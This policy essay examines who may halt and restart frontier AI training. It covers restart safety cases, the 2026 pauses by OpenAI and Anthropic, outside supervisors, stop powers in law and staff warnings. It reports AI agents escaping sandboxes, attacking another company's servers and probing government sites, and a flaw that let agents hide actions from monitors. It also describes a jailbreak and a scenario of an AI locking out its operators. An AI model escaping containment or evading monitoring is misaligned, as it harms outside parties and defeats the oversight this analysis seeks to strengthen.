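Two people should have to agree before work resumes, one responsible for safety and one for the project. If they disagree, the board should decide. If the project's manager can restart the work alone, a halt does little more than alert the manager to a concern.

Suppose an engineer stops a run at 2 a.m. because an agent has broken into another company's server. Her manager reads her note at 3 a.m., blames a badly written test and restarts the run from its last checkpoint. The engineer was able to halt the run in time, and nobody punished her. But the agents are running again with the same access as before, and nobody has looked for the cause.

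The pressure to restart also grows with time. Each idle day adds to the cost, and after a week without further problems the alarm seems less urgent, even if nobody has explained what caused it.

### Who should be able to lift a halt?

The person who called the halt knows best what she saw, and if only she can lift it, nobody can reverse it without her knowledge. But she may not be qualified to judge whether the problem has been fixed, and everyone who wants work to resume will know whom to pressure. She should have a say in the decision without having to make it.

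Managers know the work well and can decide quickly, but they also answer for the schedule. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the newest models were not being monitored properly during tests. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but executives who respond to a warning this way would probably also put the schedule first when deciding whether to end a halt.

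A safety officer has less to gain from a quick restart, if nobody with a stake in the project controls the officer's job. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice-president who runs both research and safety. The company's chief research officer said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The change may well do that, but a safety officer who refuses to lift a halt could be delaying her own boss's research.

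The board faces less schedule pressure, but it depends on executives for information and may take days to meet. An outside assessor is more independent than the board, but sees and publishes only what the company allows. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's safety systems from inside the company in a pilot project, and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

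Requiring two people to agree makes a hasty restart less likely. Suppose a project manager would wrongly lift half of all justified halts, and a safety officer a fifth. If they judge independently and both must agree, they would lift only a tenth. If the officer simply follows the manager, they would still lift half.

The drawback is that they will also disagree about some mistaken halts. If the manager would promptly lift 95% of these and the officer 80%, they will agree to lift only 76%, and someone else has to settle the other 24%. Most arrangements can get stuck in some way:

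| Who lifts the halt | How it can get stuck | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| The person who called it | She is unreachable, or no repair satisfies her | Others decide after hearing her |
| Line management | It seldom does; the danger is a hasty restart | Require a second signature |
| Safety officer | The officer takes the blame for accidents but not for delays, and keeps asking for more tests | Set a deadline, after which the board decides |
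| Board | Directors split evenly or cannot meet | Use a small committee, and keep the work halted if it ties |
| Outside body | The company withholds evidence, or the assessor has no staff free | Agree in advance on what evidence is due and when |
| Safety officer and project executive | They disagree | A board committee decides within days |

### A board vote on a safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board vote on each safety case, with a supermajority required for the most consequential steps. This gives the decision to a body above the project's managers and requires the managers to explain in writing why the work is safe.

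The effect of a supermajority rule depends on whether it applies to resuming a run or to extending the halt. Suppose a nine-member board votes five to four to resume. Under simple majority rule, the run resumes. If resuming requires two-thirds of the votes, or six, the run stays halted. But if extending the halt requires two-thirds, the run resumes even if five directors vote to keep it halted. A company that wants caution in close cases should require the supermajority for resuming.

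The full board should vote on a restart only when it would be hard to reverse, such as when it involves uploading a model's weights. Asking nine directors to vote on every false alarm would be impractical, especially if the company has a couple of mistaken halts a month. Directors should also read any objections in the original, because the executives who prepare the safety case may summarise them unfairly.

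### What a restart case must contain

A safety case shows that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a case for resuming a run without internet access doesn't justify resuming it with access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it should not be the team that wants to resume the run.

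Suppose an agent has escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was meant to work in. The team's argument for resuming work might depend on three claims: investigators have found the escape route, the repair closes it, and no similar route is open. If each claim is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, there is still a 27% chance that at least one is false.

The team can strengthen its case by showing that a monitor would catch nine in ten escapes. If agents would exploit any remaining gap, the chance of an undetected escape falls to about 2.7%, assuming that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. If one flaw could defeat both, the chance could be close to 27%. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds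 of their actions from monitoring.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That wording covers restarts as well as new runs. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment.

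Combining OpenAI's guidelines with the needs of a restart, a case should contain at least:

- **The incident and its cause.** OpenAI recommends keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.
- **The repair and the tests of it.** OpenAI suggests using saved copies of frontier models to attack the sandboxes and the systems around them, after checking that the attack itself is safe.
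- **The model's behaviour.** The team should report whether the model recognises tests. OpenAI wants limits on this that would block a run.
- **Anything the model may have affected.** A misaligned model may have produced training data or graded another model's work, so pausing it is not enough if its output is still in use.
- **The remaining risks and objections.** OpenAI's guidelines include pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why. The team should also show that it can stop the run again and return to an earlier checkpoint.

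Several senior leaders would review the case, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the case and for the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

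These vetoes would be a real improvement on the Preparedness Framework. But the chief executive makes the final decision under that framework, and it is unclear whether he could overrule a veto. Two of the vetoes are also less independent than they look if the head of safety still reports to the vice-president of research.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says that ideally the board and technical staff would also have vetoes, so that one level of management does not hold them all. If every engineer had a veto, the most pessimistic one would always decide and would block many sound restarts. One elected staff delegate could bring in a view from outside management without causing that problem.

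### Why the strongest models may not get a full safety case

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case for resuming training is even harder to make rigorous. Aircraft designers can test the aircraft they intend to fly, but this safety case has to cover a model that does not exist yet and may have abilities that the tested checkpoint lacked.

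In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework for them.

Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI's approach depends on listing the ways a run could go wrong, which leaves out failures nobody thought of. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he still wants OpenAI to follow them. He also wants the company to count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Counting these attempts would improve the case for a restart, because a blocked escape shows both that the sandbox worked once and that the model tried to get out.

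When a full safety case is impossible, the company can often resume a smaller version of the work. A run with no internet access, fewer chips and frequent checks needs a narrower safety case than the original run. This can also break a deadlock, because a safety officer who cannot approve the whole run may be able to approve part of it.

Some doubt will remain even after a full assessment. It should count against resuming if a restart could do irreversible damage, or if the team cannot explain harm that has already happened. In other cases, the company should ask what more time would achieve. For example, if an undetected escape would cost $10 billion, the 2.7% chance of one represents an expected loss of $270 million. Halving that chance would save $135 million, enough to pay for almost 19 more days of idle chips at $7.2 million a day. But the extra days would only delay the decision if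 nobody can suggest a test or repair that would reduce the risk.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work voluntarily in 2026. The table leaves out the suspension a government ordered in June and GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled. "Apparently" marks an inference from what the company said it had stopped.

| | OpenAI, long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | OpenAI, reinforcement learning (disclosed 18 August) | OpenAI, largest planned run (disclosed 18 August) | OpenAI, most capable models (September) | Anthropic (disclosed 31 August) |
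|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Internal access to one model | Training of the latest models intended for deployment | One frontier reinforcement-learning run | Training, evaluation and internal use | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments |
| What continued | Apparently work on other models | Some research and customer products | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Apparently work on less capable models | Apparently lower-risk environments |
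| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Restart condition | New tests, monitoring and user controls | Secure environments and wider monitoring | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Confidence in additional safeguards | Unclear |
| Who checked | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, using its own AI agents | Unclear |
| How long | Unclear | Two weeks | Until 28 August | 11 days | Several weeks for the environments |

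OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case, in which the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff using it saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control over the model.

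In the days after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, but many uses of Astra were still on hold in mid-August. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments, which makes sense because researchers may need to run the model to find out what went wrong. The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI later confirmed that the pause "did not halt all research".

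In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would end its pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape that caused the pause to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

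OpenAI made at least one good use of the 11 days, which was to set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and barred frontier training from the internet. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is modest reassurance, because the most capable models may be able to exploit harder routes.

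### What the pauses lacked

No one outside the company appears to have had to agree to any of these restarts. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found in their separate pilot, although The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. On the earlier figures, three more days for an outside check would cost up to $21.6 million in idle chips. That would be worth spending if the check had more than about a 1 in 460 chance of preventing a missed flaw from causing a $10 billion disaster.

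In its August post, OpenAI also did not say who ordered the pauses or who would decide when to end them. By November it had introduced safety reviews, but it said only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in them, so it remained unclear who would make these decisions.

The conditions for restarting left a lot of room for judgment. "More evidence of alignment" is a sensible requirement, but an engineer could not have used it to show that a restart was premature. OpenAI wrote its own requirements for restarting its largest run. It resumed training in October, three days after publishing its safety-case guidelines, and it is unclear whether leaders with vetoes reviewed a safety case first. The company did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so outsiders could not question it for three weeks.

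US government guidance leaves the decision to resume work with the executives whom a right to halt is supposed to constrain. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, work may resume once senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Developers should also confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and keep the model weights and environments that investigators need.

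### A restart procedure

A company could adopt the following procedure for halts of training or internal use. The proposed deadlines run from the start of the halt.

1. **Within an hour,** the duty officer secures the logs and the latest checkpoint. A reviewer from the safety team and another from the project read the engineer's reasons. They can resume the work immediately if they both find a harmless explanation that fits the evidence.
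2. **Within a day,** the engineer receives a written answer, whether or not work has resumed. It tells her what the reviewers found, what they decided and why. If the halt continues, a senior safety officer and the executive responsible for the project take over.
3. **Within seven days,** the project team submits a restart case. Someone who did not design the repair tests it, preferably an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company. The engineer has one more day to add an objection.
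4. **Within nine days,** the safety officer and the executive each approve or refuse the restart in writing.
5. **Within twelve days,** if either has refused, a board committee whose members own no shares decides. A tie leaves the work halted. If the restart would be hard to reverse, the full board votes instead and needs a two-thirds majority.
6. **After approval,** the work resumes in stages, with limited permissions at first. If the same alarm sounds again, the work stops and the procedure starts over.

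If anyone misses a deadline, the work stays halted and the decision passes to the next level, so a safety officer cannot prolong a halt by never replying. If a difficult repair takes longer than seven days, the committee should set a new date and review the halt at least once a month. Without an extension, the longest dispute would last about as long as OpenAI's September pause and leave up to $86.4 million of chips idle.

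The committee may sometimes resume work over the safety officer's refusal, but the chief executive should not be able to do this alone. The record of such an override should name each director who voted for it and include the officer's objection, the directors' reasons and any conditions they set. The company should send the record within a day to the engineer, the rest of the board and any embedded evaluator.

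Having to sign an override may make directors more careful. It may also make them too cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster after a restart but would not trace the harm from a long halt to any particular person. The company should therefore record refusals to restart in the same way, naming whoever kept the work halted and stating what evidence would change their mind.

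## Who outside the company could impose or uphold a halt?

At present, only governments can force a leading AI developer to stop. The US government did so in June 2026 using a law meant for exports, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Independent evaluators can examine models and publish warnings. But according to *Who Can Say No?*, as of October 2026 no leading developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop its work.

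### Why an internal right needs support

A company that creates a right to halt pays the people who administer it and can repeal the right. Writing the right into employment contracts protects current staff, but the company can leave the clause out of new contracts. Companies can also drop commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Competition also makes it hard for a company to halt alone. In the earlier example, losing $1 billion of business raised the probability of disaster needed to justify a 30-day halt from 4.3% to 24%. Much of that business would go to rivals that kept working. If the rivals had to stop too, customers could not switch to them, and the threshold would fall back towards 4.3%. Executives who would reject a 30-day halt for their company alone might therefore accept one that applied to everybody.

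An outsider could impose a halt that nobody inside had called, or uphold one by preventing executives from ending it early. Upholding a halt is easier because an employee has already found the hazard and stopped the work, and the outsider only has to judge whether the case for restarting is good enough.

### An evaluator or a supervisor?

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors, proposes in detail how to give an outsider the power to impose a halt. It distinguishes an evaluator, who can only look and warn, from a supervisor, who can also stop the work. The proposal is modeled on bank supervision. A bank's supervisor begins with a question, can follow it with a warning and then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. Bankers take the question seriously because they know the supervisor can escalate to these measures.

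Each AI developer would have a team of supervisors on its premises, with the same access as employees. The arrangement would work as follows:

- Developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own supervisors directly.
- A supervisor takes a concern to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
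- The supervisor can stop only the actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.
- An emergency stop is short, and only the independent body can extend it.
- The developer has a fast right of appeal. Anyone who overrides a stop has to publish their name and reason.

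The person who holds the stop would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss her.

The paper also proposes that the supervisor record how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would state in advance which checks it must finish before the next big step. The supervisor could then object to a new training run if the review of the last model was incomplete, without having to show that either model was dangerous.

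The list of actions that can be halted has gaps. It covers the start of a large training run, but does not clearly cover a hazard that appears halfway through. It also omits internal use, unless the model is acting as an agent outside its sandbox. A longer list would help, but developers would be less willing to sign it.

The independent body is the least finished part of the plan. The paper outlines a body of five to seven members that judges whether companies have properly explained who can halt their work and updates its findings every six months. The outline compares its power to that of a Swedish council of judges that can criticise a proposed law but cannot block it. Yet the body is also meant to decide whether to extend an emergency stop. It could not do that at short notice, even outside working hours, without on-call technical staff and access to the evidence, so either it would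 have to be much larger or a second body would have to make those decisions.

A supervisor may also have the power to order a halt but not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The paper proposes recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, as well as decisions to order a halt.

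Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which is a reason for some caution about how much record-keeping they want. But their case for independent pay and a power to stop does not depend on anyone buying such tools.

### Would a contract hold?

Developers could set all this up by contract, without waiting for a law. The authors accept that a contract would be weakest when it mattered most, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They also want the stops to take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign is not at a disadvantage, but a few companies could then keep the stops from taking effect by refusing to sign.

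The paper's precedent is the New York clearing house, where banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the other members to do business. But an AI developer would lose little by leaving a supervision scheme, unless its investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers insisted that it stay. The paper urges these groups to insist, and regards law as necessary in the long run.

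### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Amodei cited bank supervision as a model, but *Who Can Say No?* argues that his plan omits the features that make bank supervision work, namely independent pay, an escalation process and the power to act at the end of that process.

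According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing an unacceptable risk, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, each developer would engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The agency, rather than the evaluator, would have the power to stop a model. The United States has no such agency, so for now the evaluator's evidence goes to the company and the public.

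No publicly known term of OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations lets an assessor stop a training run, a release or a restart.

It would help uphold halts if developers also promised in these contracts not to lift any halt longer than a day until the evaluator had examined the repair and given a written opinion. Executives could still restart the work against the evaluator's advice, but only after this review. After the pauses of 2026, work seems to have restarted before anyone outside had looked at the repair. Developers might accept this requirement more readily than a veto. The evaluator would need a deadline, because a short-staffed one could otherwise prolong a halt by weeks.

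### What the law lets governments stop

Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* surveys forty AI laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when work may resume.

The table sets out the main American and European measures.

| Measure | What it provides |
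|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Systems must have a "stop" button or similar procedure, though this duty does not yet apply |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency about risks, with no power to order a halt |
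| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would make companies build a means of shutdown into their AI systems |
| Executive Order 14,409, June 2026 | Voluntary cooperation with the government before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Voluntary promises about internal controls and outside auditors, with no halting provision |

The Commission's power is the strongest of these. It comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, and a developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power is designed for models on the European market, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, so it is unclear whether the Commission could stop a training run in Texas. A developer could also comply by withdrawing the model from Europe while continuing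 to sell it elsewhere.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California nearly went further with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The federal executive order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models before release.

The Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, including Representative Ted Lieu. A critical opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens by imagining an AI system that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks air traffic control. A kill switch that runs on those servers might well fail. Perez objects instead to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when lawmakers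 also have to decide who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who reviews it.

He proposes that developers and others have a duty to maintain a working means of stopping an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would also let authorities order an emergency stop through infrastructure, such as the data centre that runs the model. Cutting a data centre's power or network connection works even if the model controls its own passwords. The order would have to cover data centres that developers own as well as ones they rent, because a company with its own chips does not need a cloud provider's permission.

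The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why stopping an agent in one place may not be enough. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could protect its own computers but could not halt the test that produced the attack.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. US officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Fable 5 had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

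At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

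The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that requiring every company to withdraw models over such narrow problems would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

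Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but is much more doubtful about the legal method.

Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to restrict every foreign person.

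It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code, and three earlier Commerce opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. The government could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reply weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the United States exclude the finished form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the original code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. On 23 June a customer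 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the jailbreak. On 30 June its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls. Both models were back the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change.

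The order was very effective as an emergency stop, taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening against the company's wishes. A government that fears an imminent attack needs to be able to act that fast, and under the standard proposed earlier, an unproven but serious concern could justify the first few hours. The next 19 days are much harder to defend, because the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at the start and the order set no date for an independent review. If the order had been a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, officials would have had to show that body their evidence within days.

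Because the order depended on the user's nationality, it also gave the government no clear way to stop American staff from training the model further or using it inside the company. It would therefore be a poor substitute for a right to halt training.

The suspension may have made other companies more willing to agree to government requests. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, because the government had asked it to. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements. A company that had just watched a rival lose its best model might not have felt free to refuse. An article in Lawfare argues that the episode also damaged foreign customers' trust in American AI, even after the reversal, and notes that a Japanese developer advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls".

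### Could developers agree to pause together?

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers publicly called for an international capacity to slow AI development. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposes a detailed five-step plan for a narrower kind of joint pause. Developers first test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back its release. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

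They describe four versions:

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Fines and other penalties | A regulator, advised by an auditor |

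Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face a legal requirement, but they see the mutual auditor as a good compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. The auditor would see every company's results and could warn the others without the companies having to talk to each other. Under a pausing agreement, by contrast, a developer could decide that paying the penalty was cheaper than stopping.

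Joint pauses make mistakes more expensive. If five developers would each pause by mistake for one month in ten years, a rule that all must stop together would make each of them pause five times, with five times the total cost of idle chips. Companies might also abuse the rule. The leading developer could trigger a pause to hold the others back, or a weaker one could trigger it to catch up. A joint pause therefore makes most sense when rivals' models probably have the same danger, for instance because a new capability tends to appear at a certain scale. If one company's sandbox has a flaw, the others need a warning so they can check their own, but they may not need to stop. Alaga and Schuett would limit the pause to "similar" models, but don't say how to decide which models are similar.

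Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to a halt agreed between rival companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Companies that promise one another not to train or sell a model are agreeing to limit supply, which competition authorities normally try to prevent. Such an agreement may be illegal even if the motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding on price would endanger the public.

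Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to lower the antitrust risk. Each developer could make its own commitment to pause, without discussing it with the others. An auditor could pass on news of a failed test, and the developers could avoid sharing commercial secrets, fixing prices or punishing companies that stay out. Alaga and Schuett say they are not antitrust experts and recommend that developers get a formal legal opinion. Using an auditor would not remove the risk entirely, because courts can find an illegal agreement when competitors knowingly coordinate through a middleman. The contract in *Who Can Say No?* could run into the same problem, since its stops would take effect only once enough rivals had signed.

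Developers could ask the competition authorities for guidance before signing anything, and Congress could pass a limited exemption for safety pauses, as it has for some other kinds of cooperation. A law that let a regulator order the pause would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same order have not made an agreement with one another.

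## How does halting work inside a company relate to warning the public?

Staff need separate powers to halt work and to warn the public, and should usually halt first. An engineer can halt a release within minutes, but executives may later overrule her without anyone outside the company finding out. Regulators and evaluators can uphold a halt only if they hear about it, and staff are often the only people who could tell them. If an engineer only warns the public, executives cannot retract the news, but they can still release the model on schedule.

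### The 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

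Hilton and colleagues argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The companies had only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Hilton and colleagues wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, hardly anyone except current and former staff can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

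Staff are usually the only people who can see a hazard before it does damage outside the company. Outsiders sometimes find a problem first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it, but by then the agents were already inside its systems.

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Developers have done some of what it asked, although it is often unclear how much.

| What the letter asked for | What has happened since |
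|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI had released most former staff from such agreements a few weeks earlier. Whether every other developer has dropped them is unclear. |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. It is unclear whether any company's channel also reaches an independent organisation. |
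| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Some staff criticise their employers publicly. OpenAI staff still need approval before they can speak to Apollo Research without the company's involvement. |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Whether any developer has agreed to this is unclear. |

OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it already held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and that leaders kept office hours for employees with concerns, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Neither channel would help someone who wanted to stay anonymous or to reach a regulator.

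Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The confidentiality agreements they were protesting may explain the lack of detail, but readers still had little to check.

The letter's four principles all protect people who raise concerns, but none would give them the power to stop work. A signatory who thought the next day's launch was dangerous would have gained a safer way to tell the board but no way to delay the launch. The fourth principle could even delay her public warning, because the signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously, staff should use it before they publish anything confidential.

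### Halting and warning compared

| | Halting work | Warning the public |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect within minutes in most cases | Takes minutes to post, but days or months to change what the company does |
| Information revealed | Logs and test results, to colleagues who mostly have access already | Whatever she publishes, to everyone, including rivals and criminals |
| Reversibility | Reviewers can lift it the same day | She can correct it but not withdraw it |
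| Who judges the claim | Colleagues and directors, who have the evidence but also a stake in the result | Journalists, politicians and outside experts, who are more independent but have little of the evidence |
| Risk to the employee | Dismissal and the loss of unvested shares | The same, plus a possible lawsuit for breach of confidence |

A public warning should rest on stronger evidence than a short halt, because the warning could damage the company, frighten people and reveal a weakness that others can exploit.

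She can also report the hazard to a regulator or an embedded evaluator. This reveals much less than a newspaper article would, and the recipient may be able to ask the company for the evidence. But an evaluator cannot stop the work and may not be free to publish what it learns.

### A hazard found two days before a release

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights in 48 hours, and an engineer discovers that an hour of retraining removes the safeguards that stop the model from helping people make biological weapons.

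If she can halt the upload but not warn the public, she stops it within minutes. On Wednesday a colleague repeats the test and gets the same result. If the reviewers take the result seriously, the company fixes the problem or cancels the release, and no outsider learns how to defeat the safeguards. But the board may decide that the risk is acceptable because a rival has already published a similar model. She then has no way to object further, and nobody can recall the weights after the upload.

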